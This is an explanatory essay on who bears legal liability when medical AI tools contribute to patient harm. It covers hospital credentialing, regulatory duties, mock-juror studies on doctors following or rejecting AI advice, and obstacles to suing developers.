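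The surgeon and the hospital settled, and a jury found in favour of Intuitive, the robot's maker. The state supreme court threw out that verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that the maker had a duty to warn the hospital, as Horty Springer's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017) explains. In the majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens (2017) reasoned that warning the surgeon was not enough, because the hospital had bought the robot and chosen who could use it, and could not do that safely without knowing the dangers. The court also applied strict liability, so the maker could be liable for an inadequate warning however careful it had been.

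In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (2017), Eric Miller, then an appellate lawyer in Seattle and now a federal judge, called the ruling an "unwarranted expansion" of the state's law. The surgeon had the maker's manual and chose to operate on Taylor. But the hospital decided that two supervised operations were enough, and a warning could have changed that decision.

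The ruling's reasoning suits AI assistants at least as well as robots. A radiologist sees one scan at a time and can't easily tell that the software does badly on dense breasts or on images from one brand of scanner. A hospital that knew about these weaknesses could restrict the software's use or supervise more readings. But the ruling covers only Washington State, and a court would have to accept that the software is a product. The maker could also argue that a warning wouldn't inform any credentialing decision at a hospital that never decides who may use its AI assistant.

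### Negligent credentialing

Harrison Medical Center settled, so no court decided whether it had approved the surgeon too easily. Lawyers call that kind of claim negligent credentialing and trace it to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, the 1965 Illinois Supreme Court case of the young man who lost his leg. The jury's $150,000 award against the hospital was reduced by the $40,000 that the doctor had already paid to settle.

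The rule that a hospital must check that a doctor is qualified for every privilege it grants developed after *Darling*, although JD Supra's *How to Avoid Negligent Credentialing* credits *Darling* with it. The hospital in *Darling* was liable largely because its nurses did not act as a patient's leg got worse and it did not insist on a second opinion. In *Frigo v. Silver Cross* (2007), the Illinois Appellate Court more accurately called negligent credentialing a "progeny" of the liability that *Darling* had recognised.

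In *Frigo*, a hospital let a podiatrist perform advanced bunion surgery although he did not meet its written criteria. The patient later had an amputation, and the jury awarded about $7.8 million. The hospital argued that its criteria did not set an industry standard and the podiatrist had worked there for years without complaints. The court rejected both arguments, according to Katten's *Illinois Appellate Court Upholds 8 Million Negligent Credentialing Verdict* (2007).

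After *Frigo*, a cautious hospital lawyer might advise against requiring every radiologist to pass a yearly test without the software. If the hospital then let someone skip the test, a patient's lawyer could use the lapse as evidence against the hospital. But a hospital without rules also risks liability, since the court in *Darling* let the jury consider national accreditation standards as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

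The patient must also show that the doctor was negligent and that the careless grant of privileges led to the injury. In the hypothetical case, the patient would have to prove that a careful hospital would have tested the radiologist's unaided reading, found it too weak, and kept her from reading alone that morning.

### Standards for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, keep checking it after installation, and train staff for their particular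 roles. A Joint Commission certification in the responsible use of AI followed in June 2026, according to the conference slides.

Both deal mainly with how the organisation manages AI, and neither sets a test that a doctor must pass to obtain privileges. They could still matter in court, as accreditation standards did in *Darling*, because a patient's lawyer can ask why a hospital ignored published advice on monitoring.

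Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires makers to build the system so that those people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), override its output and stop it. Software that reads mammograms counts as high-risk because European device rules require an outside body to assess it.

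These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The date for programs that triage emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, is 2 December 2027.

The Act does not define competence or require anyone to test it, so a hospital might meet the duty with a training certificate. It also requires hospitals to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for many missed cancers, which can take longer to come to light.

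### Outages

Federal privacy rules require American hospitals to have contingency plans for computer failures, but those plans protect patients' data and do not cover whether doctors can work without the software. Hospitals can lose many systems at once, as they did in several countries in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed their computers.

If the hospital granted a separate privilege for reading scans without AI, it would know in advance which radiologists may read urgent scans when the AI is unavailable, perhaps only 3 of its 12.

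A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one. If the software stops analysing scans but the viewer still opens them, an unanalysed scan looks the same as one the software has found clear. Radiologists may then miss cancers, as the British breast-screening readers tended to do when their software left cancers unmarked. Hospitals should insist on a display that distinguishes "no findings" from "not analysed", which costs little compared with retraining radiologists.

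### Updates

A vendor can change a tool without any action by the hospital. Since 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a maker's plan for future changes along with the device, and the maker can then release those changes without a new review. The Minnesota Medical Association warns that vendors' contracts may also make the hospital responsible for monitoring the tool and training its users. A hospital may therefore have to manage a change it did not choose.

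An improved version can make the radiologist's results worse for a while, because she has learned where the old version fails. Suppose the old software misses 12 of 100 cancers, 9 of them in dense breasts. She knows this, looks harder there and catches 6 of those 9, plus 1 of the other 3, so together they miss 5. The new version misses only 8, but 6 of them are of a kind that the old one always marked. She catches 1 of these 6 and 1 of the 2 in dense breasts, so together they now miss 6, although the software alone misses a third fewer cancers than before.

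A hospital could adapt the differences training that airlines give pilots. Before switching versions, it could run both on a fixed set of old scans, show the radiologists the cancers that only the new version misses, and have a colleague reread their scans for the first few weeks. The vendor would have to announce the update and let the hospital delay it, terms that a hospital can demand most easily before it signs the contract. In Washington State, a hospital could also argue from *Taylor* that the maker owes it a new warning whenever an update changes the errors its doctors need to catch.

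## When a doctor is negligent for following or rejecting an AI

A hospital can decide which doctors use an AI assistant, but the doctor decides what to do with its advice about each patient. If the patient is harmed, a court may have to judge that decision. Lawyers who discuss how a court would do this often start from a scheme that the law professors W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen published in the medical journal JAMA in 2019.

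### One patient, eight paths

The scheme uses the example of a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor plans to treat her with bevacizumab. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) gives the standard dose as 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks and the unusual dose as 75 mg. The cases vary by which dose an AI recommends, whether its advice is right for this woman, and whether the doctor follows it.

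| AI recommends | Right dose for her | Doctor | Outcome | Liability likely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard | Standard | Rejects, gives high dose | Harm | Yes |
| Standard | High | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard | High | Rejects, gives high dose | Good | No |
| High | High | Follows | Good | No |
| High | High | Rejects, gives standard dose | Harm | No |
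| High | Standard | Follows | Harm | Yes |
| High | Standard | Rejects, gives standard dose | Good | No |

A patient who does well has no injury to sue over, which rules out liability in four of the eight paths. In the other four the patient is harmed, and the doctor is likely to be liable only after giving the unusual dose, whatever the AI advised.

Suppose the AI recommends the high dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the advice helps 80 patients and harms 20, who all have a good claim. A doctor who always rejects it harms 80 patients, none of whom has a good claim. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits would therefore reject the advice and harm four times as many people. Price and his co-authors drew the same conclusion, and Ridley quotes them in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* as saying that the safest way to use medical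 AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes".

One argument for the conservative rule is that the standard dose of a cancer drug rests on trials, while a doctor usually can't tell whether the AI is right about 80 patients in 100 or 30. If the figure were 30, following the unusual advice every time would harm 70 patients, while giving the standard dose would harm 30. The rule also leaves some room for judgment, because American courts generally accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors uses.

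The scheme fits choosing a treatment better than reading a scan. A doctor can fall back on a drug's customary dose, but a radiologist can't rely on custom to decide whether a particular shadow is a tumour. If she dismisses the software's mark and the shadow turns out to be cancer, she can't defend herself by pointing to standard care, since standard care required her to spot what a competent radiologist would have spotted. The patient's lawyer will cite the software's mark as evidence that she should have spotted the cancer.

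### How AI could become the standard of care

The answers in the table would change if following AI became part of standard care, which usually happens through custom. Once enough competent doctors in a specialty use a tool for a task, expert witnesses will testify that a reasonable doctor uses it. According to HealthExec, Price and his co-authors wrote that reliance on AI would probably be a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations". The respectable minority rule explains this order. A fifth of specialists following the AI's unusual advice would count as a respectable minority, and so would the last fifth still working without AI after the rest had adopted it.

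Courts can also find a customary practice negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up storm warnings. Few owners supplied radios to their tugs at the time, but the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

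American courts have rarely found doctors negligent for following their profession's customary practice. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma, a disease usually caused by pressure in the eye. Her ophthalmologists did not measure the pressure until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington State's supreme court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. The state's legislature tried to restore the customary standard a year later, and few courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

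A patient's lawyer could cite *Helling* to argue that a hospital that has already taken a scan should run it through software that looks for brain bleeds, since this adds little cost and no radiation. But someone has to interpret each alert, and false alerts lead to needless tests. The judges in *Helling*, by contrast, thought the pressure test required almost no judgment.

English judges can reach similar results through the *Bolitho* requirement that expert opinion stand up to logic. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor did not send a man back to hospital when he still felt unwell days after a head injury. An expert supported the doctor, but the courts found him negligent because a bleed, though unlikely, would have been disastrous. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites the case as evidence that courts will question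 a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

Practice guidelines may be the quickest way for AI use to become part of the standard of care. In England, a doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatment, ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from it needs to explain why. American courts usually let a jury weigh guidelines against other evidence. If a specialist society recommended an AI tool for a named task, lawyers could cite the recommendation to the jury instead of arguing about how many doctors use AI. Authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration carries less weight because it lets a company sell a tool but does not require doctors to use it.

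### Whether doctors will have to use it

Michael Froomkin and two co-authors argued in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law "will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of diagnosis. They did not welcome this, because they feared that doctors who always deferred to machines would lose the ability to notice when a machine got worse, for instance because its patients had changed. The investor Reid Hoffman has suggested, more optimistically, that failing to ask an AI for a second opinion could one day be malpractice. In reply, The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* objects that doctors are expected to use AI before there is evidence to support that expectation.

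Berz's more fundamental reply is that negligence depends on whether a person made a reasonable decision in one case, which a better average does not settle. Suppose that of 100 cancers, 80 are in ordinary breast tissue and 20 in dense tissue. The software finds 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, or 86 in all. A radiologist finds 66 and 14, or 80 in all. The software is better overall, but the radiologist would be acting sensibly if she trusted her own reading of a dense breast over the software's.

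Berz would impose a duty to use an AI only if an institution had endorsed it and doctors had both enough information to judge when it applies and help interpreting individual results. This would move some of the burden from doctors to the organisations that approve the tools. It would also mean that a doctor couldn't be at fault for failing to use software that her hospital never bought.

Her conditions may be too strict for a tool whose accuracy is well established, since doctors prescribe many drugs that nobody fully understands. If trials showed that a program found many more brain bleeds in every group of patients, a hospital that refused to run it would struggle to defend its refusal as logical, even if nobody could explain the individual alerts.

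Using an AI is also different from following it. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human to an AI that already outperformed humans made the results worse. If that holds for a particular diagnosis, requiring doctors to consult the AI would achieve little unless they usually deferred to it. A court would then have to decide when doctors must defer, and the few judges who have overruled a profession's customs did so on much simpler decisions, such as whether to carry a radio.

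### What mock jurors thought of following an AI

In the United States, juries decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, so several researchers have asked potential jurors to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used the ovarian cancer case, with doses of 900 mg and 4,500 mg. Its main analysis included 1,356 of the 2,060 American adults who completed the study in March 2020. Most of those excluded had failed questions about what they had read.

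Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard or the unusual dose and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with the American public, the German public and German doctors. They included Germany because judges there rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, report the results for 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. The average ratings in both studies were:

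| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, later study | German doctors | German public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

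(The article prints 60.07 for German doctors in the third row, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

Under the 2019 scheme, a doctor who accepts unusual advice and harms the patient is exposed to liability, while one who rejects it in favour of standard care is not. But participants in 2020 rated accepting the unusual advice slightly higher than rejecting it, and all three groups in the later study rated the two decisions about equally. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, and that malpractice law may discourage the use of AI less than scholars had feared.

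The pattern among Americans held but weakened. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the standard dose fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. The German doctors, who resemble the experts a German court would appoint, were the most lenient group. They rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice equally highly whichever dose it recommended. All of them worked at four academic hospitals, and the sample was too small to detect small differences.

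Hindsight may explain some of these ratings. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have marked a doctor down for rejecting advice that turned out to be correct, rather than for rejecting an AI. The experiment also had no version without AI, so it can't show whether having an AI makes a doctor's position better or worse.

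### What mock jurors thought of a missed diagnosis

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues included a version without AI in their 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. The participants, all adults living in the United States, answered one question, which Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, quote as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", and those who answered no were siding with the patient.

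The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The share who sided with the patient was:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

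When the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the brain-bleed case and 13 points lower in the lung-cancer case than when there was no AI. When the AI missed it too, support was not significantly higher than with no AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people fall into the trap of "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

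The whole penalty disappeared in the brain-bleed case when jurors learned the error rate. In the lung-cancer case, learning it made a difference of only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance with about 130 people per group. The researchers suggest that the severity of the outcome or the type of illness may explain why the two cases differed. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates "can actually have a big influence" on jurors.

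A patient's lawyer could also use the 50% figure against the doctor. If half of the flags are false alarms, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, and the doctor should look very carefully. The figure also depends on where the hospital uses the software. Suppose a program flags 90% of bleeds and 1% of clear scans. If 10 in 1,000 patients have a bleed, it flags 9 of them along with about 10 healthy people, so about half of its flags are false. If 100 in 1,000 have one, as might happen in a busy trauma centre, it flags 90 of them and 9 healthy people, so only 9% of its flags are false. Lawyers on each side will have a reason to quote the rate from a hospital that helps their case.

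In 2026 the same group tested whether jurors' judgments depend on how the radiologist uses the AI. In the study, published in Nature Health and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed, which the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. That 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the 2025 version without AI, so the second reading seems to remove the added risk of being found liable for missing a bleed the AI flagged.

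Jurors apparently gave credit for visible effort, even though the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times and the patient was no better off. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices face a trade-off, since reading every scan twice takes more time. A hospital that records a radiologist's opinion before showing her the software's marks, to measure her unaided skill, would create this evidence of effort anyway. The record could hurt her if it showed that she had found the tumour herself and then changed her mind because the software had not marked it.

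### Reconciling the studies

In the cancer-drug experiments, people did not punish doctors for relying on an AI that turned out to be wrong, but in the radiology experiments, they punished doctors for rejecting an AI that turned out to be right. Both findings are consistent with jurors treating the AI as a competent second opinion, so that they excuse a doctor for accepting it and expect a good reason for rejecting it.

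The size of the penalty also makes sense if the AI's advice matched ordinary care. Doctors usually investigate a suspected brain bleed, so the radiologist who dismissed the flag resembles the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, whom Americans rated lowest of all in 2020. When the AI recommended something unusual, a doctor could not both follow it and give ordinary care, and the two considerations roughly cancelled out.

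The absolute percentages are a poor guide to real trials. More than half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even without AI, while patients won only about 23% of American malpractice trials in a federal survey of cases from 2005. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and a judge's instructions, and they have to discuss the case and reach agreement. The differences between versions are more informative, but expert testimony might shrink them. An expert could explain how often the software errs, or show the jury how faint the bleed was.

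Participants did not have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm. The researchers also held the harm constant, so the ratings reflect the risk of losing a lawsuit after an injury, not the risk of injuring someone. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the AI's advice will hurt the patient should reject it, even if accepting it would look better in court. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect that doctors who feel protected will rely on AI more, even when its advice is counterintuitive. Doctors' beliefs about juries may therefore affect how they use AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

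### Knowing when to trust a better system

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors and also to know when to override it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers, a professor at its business school, as calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". A doctor can err by trusting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, and often can't see how the AI reached its conclusion. Research cited in their article found that people consistently hold the doctor more liable than the hospital, the AI's vendor or regulators.

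It is hard for a doctor to know when to follow an AI. Suppose she is wrong in 10% of cases, the AI is wrong in 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, they disagree 116 times. The AI is right in 98 of those cases and the doctor in 18. If she always follows the AI, she makes 20 errors instead of 100, but in 18 of them her own answer was right, and a patient's lawyer would ask why she ignored it. If she always follows her own judgment, she makes 100 errors, and the 98 patients for whom the AI was right can ask why she ignored it. She can do better than both policies only if something about a case helps her judge whether she or the AI is right.

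Doctors already rely on laboratory tests that detect things they cannot, and courts require only that they use reasonable care. Those tests have known error rates and accepted rules for acting on a result, which many AI tools lack. Patil and her co-authors therefore ask hospitals to provide checklists, track when the AI's advice proved right, share the results with doctors, and let them practise in simulations. With enough of that information, having followed the hospital's rule for a particular kind of disagreement with the AI could become a respectable defence.

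Doctors who fear lawsuits may use AI only when they expect it to agree with them. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics at Johns Hopkins, and his colleagues modelled such doctors and found that they consult AI mostly when they are already confident of the best treatment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, and only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Experience with the software could explain this distrust rather than fear of lawsuits, since only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

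The opposite response is defensive medicine, which means ordering tests mainly to avoid a lawsuit. At the rates used earlier, the invented radiologist dismisses about 350 of her software's 400 marks a year. If she decided this was too risky, she would call back 350 more women, nearly all of them healthy, because only about 26 of the 400 marks are on cancers. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, told Penn State that patients would suffer anxiety and discomfort and that everyone would bear the cost. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the same worry and notes that the American Medical Association wants laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

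### Real lawsuits

Researchers still rely on invented cases because, according to Tacconelli and colleagues, there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Reports of actual suits differ. Jesse Ehrenfeld, president of the American Medical Association in 2023 and 2024, is quoted in *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* as saying "We're seeing lawsuits already". Healthcare Brew wrote in April 2025 that there had been no notable AI malpractice suits, and in November 2026 experts told Bettelheim that there were few established precedents. These statements can all be true, since patients can sue and settle without a judge writing an opinion.

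Older disputes about software give some indication of what to expect. For a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched American court decisions and found 51 about physical injuries linked to software, not all of it AI. In one of the cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, the family of a man who died sued over a software-guided heart screening that had reported normal results. The case reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023, but the decision did not settle how far a doctor may rely on such software.

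Court rulings are scarce partly because cases take years to reach judgment. A patient whose cancer a doctor missed in 2024 may learn of the error in 2026, sue in 2027 and reach trial in 2029. Few doctors used AI for diagnosis until recently, and most claims settle, often on confidential terms.

A patient's lawyer may also have no reason to mention AI. To win a claim over a missed brain bleed, the lawyer needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen it. Bringing the software into the case means paying for another expert and perhaps suing a company that will fight hard. The mock-jury studies suggest this is worth the expense if the software flagged the bleed, but the lawyer first has to find out whether it did, and the records may be missing.

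Berz argues that English courts can already draw an inference against a party that failed to keep records it should have kept. If a hospital deleted the software's marks, a judge could infer that they would have supported the patient's claim. Hospitals would then have a reason to keep these records, and the records would also protect a radiologist whose software had marked nothing.

The law is "unsettled", and courts have so far relied on traditional frameworks, according to Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial*. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said at a conference that in most American states the health care provider remains the liable party when using an AI tool.

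### Patients who arrive with AI advice

Some patients now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* calls this an influence on the patient's outcome that the doctor does not directly control. None of the mock-jury studies described above tested this situation, but existing rules address most of the issues it raises.

Suppose a woman with a sore calf and slight breathlessness shows her doctor a chatbot's answer that lists a blood clot in the lung. The doctor does not have to defer to the chatbot, and must do what a competent doctor would do for a patient with those symptoms. But the doctor can no longer say that the possibility never came up. If the woman had a clot and the doctor sent her home without considering it, a jury would probably react as the mock jurors did when software had flagged the brain bleed. A short note explaining why a clot was unlikely,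 or the result of a quick blood test, would be a strong defence. Ordering a scan for every illness a chatbot lists would again be defensive medicine.

AI advice can also change what a doctor has to discuss. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about risks and reasonable alternatives, including risks they know the particular patient would consider significant. About half of American states also judge disclosure by what a patient would want to know. A man who brings a printout about a different operation has shown his surgeon what matters to him. The surgeon need not perform that operation, but should explain why it is or isn't a reasonable choice.

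A patient may refuse treatment because a chatbot advised against it. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman repeatedly declined a smear test and later died of cervical cancer. California's supreme court held that a doctor may have a duty to explain the danger of refusing. A doctor whose patient turns down a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice should explain what could happen without it and record the conversation. If the patient still refuses after a clear warning, the doctor has probably met the duty. A court could also reduce or refuse compensation because the patient contributed to the injury.

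A patient's chat with a chatbot may become evidence. It could show that the patient described chest pain to the chatbot but never mentioned it to the doctor, which would help the doctor. It could also show that the patient asked about a symptom an hour after the appointment because the doctor had dismissed the question.

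## When developers, hospitals and insurers pay

When a doctor relies on an AI assistant and a patient is harmed, the patient can in principle sue the developer and the hospital as well as the doctor. Under American law, the doctor is the easiest of the three to hold liable.

### Why claims stop at the doctor

The software developer escaped liability in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), the Alabama heart-screening case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes this to the developer's licensing agreement, which left final medical decisions to doctors.

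A developer's contract with a clinic may state that the doctor makes the final decision. Patients never sign these contracts, and a contract normally binds only the people who made it, but the clause can still help the developer as evidence of what it agreed to do. If the developer promised only to supply a tool, interpreting the result was the doctor's job, and a patient suing the developer for negligence has to overcome that division of work. But any developer can add the clause at no cost, and it may not match what the doctor does in practice. A clinic may buy screening software because its own doctors don't interpret such tests, and the doctor's "final decision" may then consist of passing on the result.

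A patient can avoid the clause by bringing a product liability claim, because American courts generally don't let a seller use a disclaimer to avoid paying for injuries caused by a defective product. This works only if the software counts as a product.

Courts have long distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as one. A program that marks a spot on a scan is much like a chart, while a chatbot that summarises treatment options is closer to the book.

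New Jersey judges consult a risk score when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. In 2020 another federal appeals court held that the score was not a product, partly because it offered only information and recommendations. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that courts remain reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it informs or advises. Patients' lawyers increasingly argue that software is a product when it is part of a device, or when the developer markets it as influencing clinical outcomes.

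The learned intermediary doctrine, which lets makers warn the doctor instead of the patient, is a further obstacle. A federal appeals court introduced the phrase in 1966 in a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. It reasoned that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks and can pass on the warning. A patient can get past the doctrine by showing that the warning was inadequate, but must usually also prove that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

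That reasoning fits an AI assistant poorly. Suppose a developer warns the hypothetical radiologist that its software misses more cancers in dense breasts. About half of American women over 40 have dense breasts, so the warning covers roughly 2,500 of the 5,000 scans she reads in a year. She still doesn't know which of the scans the software cleared contain a cancer. She can look harder at all 2,500, but she can't use the warning as a doctor would use one that a drug harms people with kidney disease. The doctrine also doesn't cover design defects, and in Washington State makers must also warn the hospital under *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*.

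Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, protects a smaller group of makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court barred the patient's claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter in its most demanding review, and a state jury could not impose different requirements. In 1996 the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older device. Most AI devices reach the market through this easier route, so their makers can rarely use the defence.

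New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take a third route, called De Novo. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered whether a De Novo authorisation blocks injury claims. The case did not involve AI, but the diabetic eye program IDx-DR took the same route, so makers of new kinds of AI device have an interest in whether this defence succeeds.

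A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from FDA regulation, provided that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The exemption gives developers a reason to describe their software as advising doctors, who make the final decision, and the same description helps developers in court.

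Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarises a review of 803 court cases that yielded the 51 decisions on software injuries. It explains that patients struggle to meet the requirements of product liability law because they can't see inside the system. Software also tends to work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that anyone should have foreseen a particular error.

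When software misses a tumour, the patient's expert may need the training data, test results and complaints from other hospitals to find the defect, whereas an engineer can examine a burst catheter directly. Courts make defendants hand over documents only if the claim survives an early request for dismissal, so the patient has to describe the defect plausibly before seeing the documents that would reveal it. Many states also require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. For an AI model, that could mean showing that a model trained on different data would have caught this tumour without causing as many misses elsewhere.

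### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, and this protects the system.

Her examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. A control-room light led the operators to believe that a valve was shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. More recently, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

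The driver was careless, which shows the difficulty with Elish's idea. The nearest human often did something wrong, and holding people responsible gives them a reason to pay attention. The idea is strongest when the human had no real chance to catch the error. Bettelheim reports two ways this could happen in medicine. An AI system that sorts patients by urgency could misjudge a case without the attending doctor's knowledge. A system could also make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might be unable to check the information behind it.

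Courts can hold companies responsible even when a professional made mistakes, as the Paris appeal court did when it convicted Airbus and Air France despite the pilots' errors. Doctors, though, seem to expect the blame. Medical Economics describes focus groups that law professor Sara Gerke's team ran with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons generally accepted final responsibility even when they used AI, and most doubted that a manufacturer would bear much liability without a clear defect. Some wanted shared accountability when a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.

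Blame and payment can also fall on different people. A doctor's insurer usually pays, but any malpractice payment made on behalf of a named American doctor goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals must check when they grant privileges and every two years afterwards. A payment made only on the hospital's behalf is not recorded there against the doctor, so even a fully insured doctor has a reason to care whose name is on the settlement.

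### Claims against the hospital

Employer liability is the simplest way for a patient to recover money from someone other than the doctor, and it applies whether or not software contributed to the mistake. The patient still has to prove that the doctor was negligent, so employer liability adds a defendant with more money but doesn't help when a bad tool misled a reasonable doctor.

Patients can sue a hospital for its own negligence. According to Medical Economics, hospitals risk liability if they fail to vet and govern their tools, which includes validating them, training staff, arranging patients' consent and auditing results. Doctors rarely decide how software is selected, maintained or updated. Patients have sued hospitals over these decisions, according to a summary of the court cases by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH).

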